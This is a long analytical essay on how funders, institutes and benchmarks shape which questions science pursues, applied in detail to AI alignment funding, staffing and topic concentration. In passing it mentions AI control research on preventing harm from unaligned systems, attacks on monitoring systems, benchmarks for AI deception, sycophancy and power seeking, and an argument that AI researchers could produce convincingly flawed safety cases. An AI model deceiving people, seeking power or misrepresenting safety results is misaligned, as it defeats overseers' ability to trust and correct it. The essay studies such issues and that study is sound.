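Flexner's Rockefeller Institute, later Rockefeller University, had a single endowment but let its department heads choose their problems. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) reports that this fairly small organisation made more major biomedical discoveries in the twentieth century than any other. Hollingsworth and his colleagues had carried out case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

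The Institute and Weaver's programme both drew on Rockefeller money, and in both the money was centralised. At the Institute, though, the choice of questions was distributed, so funding can be centralised without centralising that choice.

Hollingsworth attributes organisations' repeated success to several features. These organisations could hire people and start new lines of work without following the norms of outside disciplines. Their scientists came from a moderate range of specialties and talked often, including over meals. Their leaders recruited well, criticised work rigorously without discouraging people, and had a sense of where research was heading. In his account, leaders matter largely through whom they hire and how those people talk to each other.

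Hollingsworth's evidence has a selection problem. He counted a discovery as major if it won or nearly won a big scientific prize. He used several prizes, along with Nobel nominations and shortlists up to 1940, so he did not depend on one committee's taste. But like Beadle's count of Nobel laureates, a list of prizes leaves out failures, and it can't show which good questions nobody at the Institute took up.

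Luck will also make some organisations look special. If each of 200 organisations made an average of one major discovery per century, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them made five or more in a century. The Institute kept succeeding for decades, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success. Hiring is a more serious alternative explanation, because a rich institute can recruit people who would have made discoveries anywhere. Its record would then reflect its recruitment more than the freedom it gave them.

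Hollingsworth partly answers this by comparing the successful organisations with a control group that had excellent reputations but rarely made major discoveries. Having distinguished scientists was evidently not enough. But he and his colleagues identified the discoveries before examining the organisations behind them, and knowing that an organisation had succeeded may have made them more likely to see flexibility and visionary leadership in it.

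### Do funders change what scientists study?

In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed studies of how funding and other forms of governance change the content of research, and found that very little was known. Researchers who study science policy and those who study how scientists produce knowledge had drifted apart and rarely used each other's work. Studies of funding agencies mostly examined how panels choose between proposals, and few examined how those choices changed what scientists did.

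The few studies that did examine this relied mostly on interviews. Scientists reported moving towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics because they expected grant panels to prefer them. Panels also favour proposals close to an applicant's earlier work, so scientists who want to change topic sometimes start the new work secretly with money from an existing grant. Others describe the work they wanted to do anyway in terms that suit the funder, much as Flexner had warned when he argued against Weaver's plan. Interviews can't show how common each response is, because people may not know or admit why they chose a topic.

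An Australian study that Gläser and Laudel discuss compared ways of funding medical research. Work funded by competitive project grants was cited more than work without any grant, but the most cited work came from researchers on block grants, which give an institution money without tying it to particular projects. This fits Hollingsworth's account of the Rockefeller Institute, though governments may simply give block grants to institutions that are already strong.

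Researchers have since measured content more directly, as Azoulay and his co-authors did with references and keywords, and Stoeger and his co-authors with genes.

Targeted funding may work better, at least within a narrow area. In 2014 a British consortium began a concentrated effort on Parkinson's disease. Phan and colleagues found that recorded information about the molecular function of PARK7, a protein linked to the disease, grew sixfold between 2013 and 2014, and they think the consortium is the likely cause. Some of this growth may come from people entering older results into the database. A larger American project to study neglected proteins, which began in 2017, has not visibly reduced the overall imbalance, but it covered only three protein families and the figures stop in 2022.

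These results come almost entirely from mature biomedicine, and how far they apply to preparadigmatic fields is doubtful. Azoulay and his co-authors point out that gatekeeping might help a field "in its inception" by giving people shared assumptions and methods to build on. The phage treaty is an example of that benefit, but they can't test the idea with their data. These studies would also be hard to repeat in a young field. Researchers there may disagree about whether a result has been replicated, and they have no equivalent of the human genome, which gave Stoeger and his co-authors a nearly complete list of what people could have studied.

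## Who chooses the questions in alignment research?

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research programme by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. It was the closest thing alignment research then had to an agenda. Soares and Fallenstein asked mathematical questions about idealised agents, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and how people could design an agent that lets them correct it.

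Few machine learning researchers were interested. In the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), the researcher David Krueger recalled hoping around that time that experts would have good reasons not to worry about AI. Instead, they told him they had never thought about it and weren't going to. Victoria Krakovna, now at Google DeepMind, remembered organising conferences to get the two communities to talk to each other at all.

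*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave machine learning researchers questions that suited their tools. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, from Google, OpenAI and two universities, imagined a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess so that it could no longer see any dirt. Researchers could test such failures in small experiments, whereas MIRI's questions mostly needed new mathematics. Claude Shannon had similarly given engineers a narrower question than Norbert Wiener's.

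Amodei and Olah helped found the AI company Anthropic in 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that MIRI ended its technical research in 2024, and lists it as an advocacy organisation with about five staff.

Outside the companies, most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to an estimate in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled reference page.

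Meanwhile, research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026, calls this today's primary alignment technique. By developing it, company researchers also created many of the questions about its weaknesses.

### The money in 2026

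Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient Giving with other philanthropic funders, but the comparison is an estimate because many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

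| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 74% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Using its own total for 2025 lowers the first figure to 71%. Economists express concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. By that measure, AI safety philanthropy had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and will have 2.6 in 2026. According to the bulletin, its figures count some money twice because funders give to each other.

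The table covers AI safety in general, and alignment may get only a small part of the money. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's funding in 2024 vary widely. Its own figure is $168 million for AI safety in general. Longterm Wiki quotes an analysis that found $28 million in technical safety grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models do. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. Unpublished grants may explain some of the gap. Transformer is a news site and discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

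Governments contribute less. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), awarded about £27 million ($36 million). ARIA, another British agency, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, made 27 grants totalling $10 million in 2025.

### Jobs and training

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations in 2025, compared with about 300 in 2022. AISI had about 50, Anthropic 40, the model-testing group METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The analysis used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. One commenter objected that this misses researchers, especially academics, who work on safety without belonging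 to a safety organisation. The list also includes Apart Research twice.

In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the companies' safety staff and got a much higher number. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their workforce. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, thirteen times the other estimate. "Safety" can include policy work and the moderation of harmful content as well as alignment research, and Mentat doesn't say which of these Olson counted.

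The large AI developers therefore employ about 15% of technical safety researchers on the lower count, or about 40% using Olson's count instead. Their spending is even harder to estimate. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, which is only a guess, four companies together would spend about as much as Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Training programmes influence what newcomers study. In the largest, MATS, each participant spends several months on a research project mentored by an established researcher. The programme's organisers choose the mentors, who then pick participants to work on problems close to their own. Longterm Wiki estimates that 78% of MATS alumni work on alignment and that the programme takes more than 100 people a year. Delbrück's phage course took ten years to train about 130. One year's intake at MATS equals about a sixth of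 the 620 researchers, so the choice of mentors could noticeably change what the field studies.

Anthropic's own researchers mentor the fellows in its fellowship. According to the same wiki, the fellowship pays $2,100 a week and Anthropic hires more than 40% of the fellows full-time, so it is a route into the company's research programme as well as a form of training.

### Models and forums

Some questions require access to the strongest AI models, and the models' developers decide who gets it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that companies have begun to restrict models they consider too dangerous for general release. One is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, and within days the US Commerce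 Department ordered the company to suspend it.

AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. Resolution expects that independent groups will need expensive security before companies share unreleased models with them, and gives this as one reason for being large. Researchers without access can still do mathematics or study weaker models, but they can't check whether a result holds for the models that worry people most.

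Online forums are a milder influence. Krueger and Krakovna both read about AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong before they worked on it. AISI published its list of fundable topics on LessWrong's sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, and Resolution announced itself there. Resolution's founders listed themselves alphabetically, except that they put Irving first because a post from a less established account would have gone through a lengthy screening. Moderators can delay newcomers this way, but they can't stop anyone from publishing elsewhere.

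### One call for proposals

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI staff and their collaborators wrote the list of topics. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists eight authors for its introduction, including Irving, then AISI's chief scientist. They deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. To attract people from other fields, they organised the list by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

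Still, The Alignment Project said that the extra detail on some topics reflected what its teams had worked on, not what mattered most, and it welcomed proposals on other topics. Many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. One method is debate, where two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Applicants who wanted more ideas could consult the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

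Applicants had six weeks to send a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. The published timetable allowed a week to judge these submissions. AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101.

Each shortlisted applicant could then spend four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned by AISI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications, and sponsors were not allowed on the panel that judged their own applicants. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

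In February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants for projects in eight countries. At least 740 applicants had failed, about 700 of them at the first stage. The rules mention the other funders' criteria only at the second stage. Sixteen organisations backed the fund by then, but AISI had rejected most of the unsuccessful applicants itself, based on short submissions.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what changes when designers can make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are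 testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the models easier to predict.

AISI picked these three to illustrate the range, so they may not be typical. But they suggest that the call reached people outside the usual organisations, much as Weaver's officers recruited physicists and chemists to biology.

AISI had promised a second round of the programme for the summer of 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and others from the team that ran the call had left to start Resolution with Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. AISI's notice gives no reason for the change, but these departures probably made a second round harder to run.

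Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times what the Alignment Project had awarded to 60 projects. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and a small part is for grants to other groups. The founders plan to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom to choose their topics and staff. This arrangement is closer to Flexner's Rockefeller Institute than to Weaver's project grants.

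### The reasons they give

Coefficient Giving says it is moving fast mainly because AI might transform the world within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be large enough to use them well. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, got $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Few committees could decide that quickly, but the speed leaves little time to ask people who might disagree.

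Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. It says that staff time limits its impact more than anything else. One remedy is to make larger grants. Another is to request proposals on subjects it chooses, as it did in 2025 with about $40 million for 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. It also tries to create organisations that it thinks should exist. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

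UK AISI's alignment team is more worried about how researchers pick problems. It argues that the most critical problems are hard for anyone to identify, so researchers drift towards ones that are elegant or easy to test. To find the critical ones, the team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for claims that nobody can yet support. AISI also says it publishes its research agenda partly to spur other research bodies and encourage funding.

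Companies tend to argue that safety researchers need access to very capable models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic maintained that some safety problems appear only in such models. It also described a portfolio of research meant to cover cases where alignment turns out to be easy and cases where it turns out to be very hard.

Resolution's founders think that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental, and that researchers who join a company to try something else get drawn into its urgent work. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is too hard. Their view deserves some weight because Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, but they were also making a case for funding a rival organisation.

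### How separate are the deciders?

Alignment research is spread across many organisations, but its funding and access to models look fairly centralised. Many of these organisations also share people and ideas.

Buck Shlegeris, for example, runs Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from systems that may not be aligned. He is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025), the fund's topic list on AI control, names someone called Buck, apparently Shlegeris, as an author. Redwood is also one of the three organisations whose own lists AISI recommended, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

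Bengio, another of the fund's advisers, founded LawZero, which received a grant from the fund. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction, while a separate panel judged the applications, so Bengio may have had no part in the grant. A third adviser, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million to the fund.

Staff also move between funders, companies and grantees. Irving has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI, and now leads Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $25,000 grant in 2023 to Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher. Bloom later joined AISI and co-wrote its topic list with seven others. Some of this is unavoidable in a field of several hundred people, since anyone who knows enough to judge a proposal has probably worked with someone who wrote one.

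Funders often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research organisation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced a new fund called Lightcone Commons, which got its first money from sources including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype) and an older fund. An applicant may seem to have several funders to approach when the same few donors supply the money.

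Those donors' fortunes also rise and fall together. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, and the company has pledged another 5% of its own, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. One person Chen consulted guessed that there was at least a 10% chance that AI companies would lose most of their value within two years. If that happened, even funders who otherwise disagreed would all have to cut their budgets at once.

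There is also evidence that funders judge independently. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The OpenAI Foundation emphasises biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. These funders do differ, but mostly over which parts of AI safety to fund. A researcher with an unusual idea about alignment itself might still find that most of them ask the same few experts about it. Measuring how correlated their judgements are would require comparing their decisions on the same proposals, including the ones they refused.

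Manifund tries to spread decisions more widely by giving individuals, called "regrantors", budgets to grant as they choose. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, so industry insiders control some of this money too.

The history of Timaeus shows how small funders can still matter. Four regrantors, including Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave it its first $143,000 in August 2023. *When you donate can matter more than where* reports that Timaeus then received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn and $3.5 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, before the merger into Resolution. The regrantors had backed Timaeus about two years before Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, made these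 grants.

Manifund calculates that if Timaeus had been a startup, the original stake would now be worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million. But this calculation measures success by how much money a group later raises, mostly from Coefficient Giving. A regrantor who backed an equally good idea that Coefficient Giving disliked would get no credit.

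## Which alignment questions are neglected, and is groupthink the cause?

### What safety researchers publish

Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers at leading AI conferences are about three topics. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model found 2,182 papers mainly about safety, which Silva and Oduro defined as aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI systems, and gave each one main topic.

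| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to misleading inputs) | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour | 91 | 4.2% |
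| Agent foundations (theories of agency) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Interaction of several AI systems | 19 | 0.9% |
| Nine other topics | 69 | 3.2% |

On the measure that gave AI safety philanthropy the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025, these 19 topics amount to about five.

Conference papers reflect the effort in some areas better than in others. AI control has only two papers in this count, although Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $70 million for Redwood Research. Control researchers often publish reports and forum posts instead, and a conference paper about attacking a monitoring system might be counted as red-teaming. There are 11 papers on tests of dangerous capabilities, but according to one analysis, evaluations and benchmarks of all kinds received most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024.

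How neglected a topic appears also depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro class most work on discrimination as ethics, so the topic is nearly absent from their count of safety research. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition on an overlapping set of conferences and finds over 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone, where Silva and Oduro found 1,282. Discrimination and hate speech together form one of the two largest topics in its count.

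*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a volunteer survey of the field, counts research agendas instead of papers. It lists 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, the problem of building systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the exact numbers mean little, but a four-to-one gap probably reflects a real difference.

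AI companies concentrate on much the same topics as everyone else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 20% of the papers from AI companies (255 of 1,272) and 14% of those from universities (438 of 3,140). In their safety papers, the companies mostly studied alignment and testing. They published little on policy or on what happens after a model's release.

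### When is a small share too small?

Suppose each doubling of the number of papers on a topic adds the same amount of useful knowledge. The value of one more paper is then proportional to the topic's importance divided by the number of papers it already has. Interpretability has 40 times as many papers as interaction between AI systems, so the next paper on interaction would be worth more unless interpretability were at least 40 times as important.

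That would make almost every small topic look neglected, which is a reason to distrust the assumption about doubling. One more paper adds nothing if a topic needs a critical mass of people, like the slow-starting methods in Kitcher's model, or if nobody has a workable method for it. A month of experiments and three years of mathematics also each count as one paper. And the people working on a question may belong to another field and never submit to these conferences.

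Showing that a research direction is neglected requires an argument about its value, its difficulty and who else is working on it. Advocates have tried to make this case for theories of agency, the interaction of AI systems and the study of human institutions.

### Theories of agency

Agent foundations, the main subject of MIRI's 2014 programme, is the study of what any goal-directed system must be like, whatever it is built from. Its attraction is that a general result might outlast the current models, which change quickly. A theorem about agents can't expire when new models behave differently, as an experimental finding can. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened.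 Six of the eleven findings about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had expired.

But a theorem may never be useful, because it may not describe the systems people build. The expired findings were also mostly about mistakes that better models no longer make, such as miscounting letters. Findings about models' preferences and judgement lasted longer, and these are closer to what alignment researchers worry about.

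The main argument against more theory is the record of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that basically all progress in deep learning came from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expects the same of alignment. MIRI, which knew the theoretical approach best, gave it up because it thought the work was going too slowly to help in time. That is a reason to doubt the pace of the work, but not its questions.

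AI has since begun solving difficult open problems in mathematics at "a remarkable clip" (Hall and Myers 2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*). If a researcher can state a question about agents as a precise conjecture, a proof may now be easy to get. The hard part is finding a conjecture that matters for real systems, and a few dozen people who are good at that might be more useful than a large institute devoted to proofs. So the case for a modest increase is now stronger, but only for people who can connect the mathematics to actual models.

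### Many AI systems at once

Two AI systems can each serve their owner faithfully and still cause harm together. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together would benefit the shops and hurt the customers. Negotiating programs told never to back down could wreck a deal that both owners wanted. Testing each system alone would not reveal these problems.

Groups of AI agents also behave differently from single ones in less dramatic ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set five AI agents to work on one research problem and let them read each other's results on a forum. Without the forum, the agents' best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with it. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be luck, but nobody can study this kind of effect with one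 agent.

The neglect of interactions between AI systems looks like the most convincing of the common complaints, with 19 papers on the subject in six years. Economists have studied collusion and bargaining for generations, and computer security researchers know a lot about networks of untrustworthy programs. A reliable way of making one system honest would also help when there are a thousand of them. But a theory of bargaining between firms doesn't show what language models do when they bargain, and companies are already deploying them in groups. The experiments are also cheap and don't require a new theory.

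### The people around the models

Technical results protect people only if organisations act on them. A company might have an excellent test for deception and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release one. Whether staff report bad news and whether managers listen are questions about institutions. Silva and Oduro count 21 papers on policy and governance among the 2,182. About 1% of the safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a deployed system.

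The count is more misleading here than it is for interacting systems. Political scientists, lawyers and sociologists have their own journals, and someone who studies how companies make decisions has little reason to submit to a machine learning conference. In the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, studies of people are about ten times as common and audits about twelve times as common. A machine learning researcher who switched to studying institutions might do worse work than the people who already study them.

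Work that concerns both AI ethics and AI safety can still be overlooked. Silva and Oduro give the example of harm to Black people. Several papers found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented these harms as ethics problems, although safety measures had caused them. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms, and no safety paper named Black communities.

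Silva and Oduro expected this result from their theory, and their definition of safety partly guarantees it. To guard against that, they coded the vocabulary separately from the category and stated beforehand which findings would prove them wrong. The gap in readership seems real. To address it, people who build filters need to read the existing work and test for the harm, which takes much less work than founding a new research field.

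### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, thinks the whole field has drifted towards the wrong problems. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm. He now thinks a paradigm of sorts is forming around problems that are easy to make progress on, most of which are not the obstacles to humanity's survival.

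Wentworth attributes this mostly to selection. Newcomers who attack a hard problem usually get stuck and have nothing to show a funder, so they leave or switch. Those who choose something tractable get results, then jobs, and eventually train the next group. The field can fill up with people working on easy problems even if nobody believes those problems matter most. Wentworth also thinks that people who look directly at the hard part tend to flinch and talk themselves into working on a nearby problem. He would recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who have practice solving problems nobody has solved before.

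The selection mechanism is plausible because it has happened elsewhere. Widrow's group stopped working on multilayer neural networks and moved to antennas in much the same way, and the problem they abandoned turned out to be the important one. UK AISI's alignment team, which works quite differently from Wentworth, has a similar worry about how researchers pick problems.

It is much harder to show that today's popular work is irrelevant. Interpretability might reveal whether a model is deceiving people, and debate between AI systems directly addresses the hard problem of supervising something cleverer than its supervisor. Demonstrations of models misbehaving may be scientifically shallow but still change what governments do. Wentworth's judgment depends on a particular view of where the danger lies, and people with a different view can reasonably call the same work central.

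Others say that theorists can also stay where it is comfortable, since a theory that makes no predictions about existing systems can never fail. In their view, calling the field preparadigmatic then becomes an excuse. One commenter on Wentworth's post agreed with him but noted that if good work shows no visible results for years, funders can't tell it from bad work. Wentworth's preference for people with a record of work on hard problems is a partial answer, although it would also favour those who had the chance to build such a record.

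Choosing tractable problems has also produced important results. Delbrück's phage treaty was a decision to do this, and it helped show what genes are made of, though it also hid lysogeny. Wentworth's claim about selection could be tested fairly directly by tracking a few years' cohorts of trainees, noting which problems they started on, and checking later who was still in the field and what they were working on. If the people who started on hard problems left no more often than the rest, that would seriously weaken his explanation.

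### Benchmarks and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare their methods. Bernard Koch and David Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), use interviews and computational analysis to trace how benchmarks narrowed AI research. Early AI researchers mostly followed their own curiosity and judged each other's work by argument. After funding shrank in the 1980s, US government sponsors pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial uses. Researchers could then count a higher score as progress without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

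Newcomers could contribute quickly, and sponsors could see what they had paid for. But in Koch and Peterson's account, the field also became a monoculture. Ever larger neural networks kept winning, and a researcher with a different idea had to beat them on the same tests from the first day. They admit that the narrow field's extraordinary progress is awkward for anyone who thinks science needs free exploration.

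Benchmarks can also break a consensus. Neural networks were unfashionable in computer vision until one won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. A benchmark lets outsiders show that an idea works without first persuading people who dislike it, provided that the idea helps with what the benchmark measures.

Alignment researchers now depend heavily on automated metrics. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 94% of safety papers use them, compared with 69% of ethics papers. These metrics work well for some questions, such as how often a model obeys a harmful request, but nobody has one for others, such as whether a model would misbehave if it could get away with it. A student with a year to produce a paper has an obvious reason to pick a question that can be scored, even if the student, the supervisor and the funder all think the unscored questions matter more.

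### What automated researchers work on

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested how well they do it when benchmarks exist. The researchers chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, each with three to five benchmarks. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train each failure out of a small open model, ran them and tried again for up to 48 hours. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark for that failure, and it was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general ability.

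For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising a method for comparison. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

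The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, and the ideas they chose were very similar to one another. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Both approaches dominated the literature the agents had read. When Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues accepted only ideas that another model judged novel, the agents produced more unusual methods and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The narrowness was therefore partly a default that people can change with an instruction.

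A person still had to choose the ten failures. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues point out that without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve, and that the most dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. Automation makes questions with a benchmark much easier to answer and leaves the rest about as hard as before. Unless funders counteract this, research will probably shift further towards questions with a benchmark.

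### Can a model pick the question?

The alternative is to let AI judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026), using pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed them with a partner and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

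With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The people and the model might both do better with more time.

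Tests in other subjects have found similar results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models designed experiments on a fixed problem in AI research. The best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to get the same result. Hall and Myers compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

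*TASTE* counts as correct whichever proposal experienced researchers prefer, so it is not obvious what a high score would mean. Baig and colleagues also removed the pairs on which the researchers disagreed, and Claude wrote the proposals, many of them in answer to questions taken from projects in Anthropic's own fellowship. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is similarly limited because it scores a model by how closely its proposals match what researchers published the following year. A model that excelled at either test would be good at predicting the field's taste. If several funders used that model to screen applications, their judgements would be almost perfectly correlated.

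Automated research on unmeasured questions carries another danger. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even well-meaning AIs doing research could make a convincing case that a system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. People would then believe they had solved the problem. The argument is based on reasoning rather than cases, but it is a good reason to automate the measurable questions first. That precaution can also narrow the field.

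### What Janis meant by groupthink

Critics often blame groupthink for the narrowness of alignment research. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in the early 1970s for the specific case in which members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. He developed the idea by studying American foreign policy. In 1961, President Kennedy's advisers approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba although several had doubts, but much the same people handled the missile crisis well the following year.

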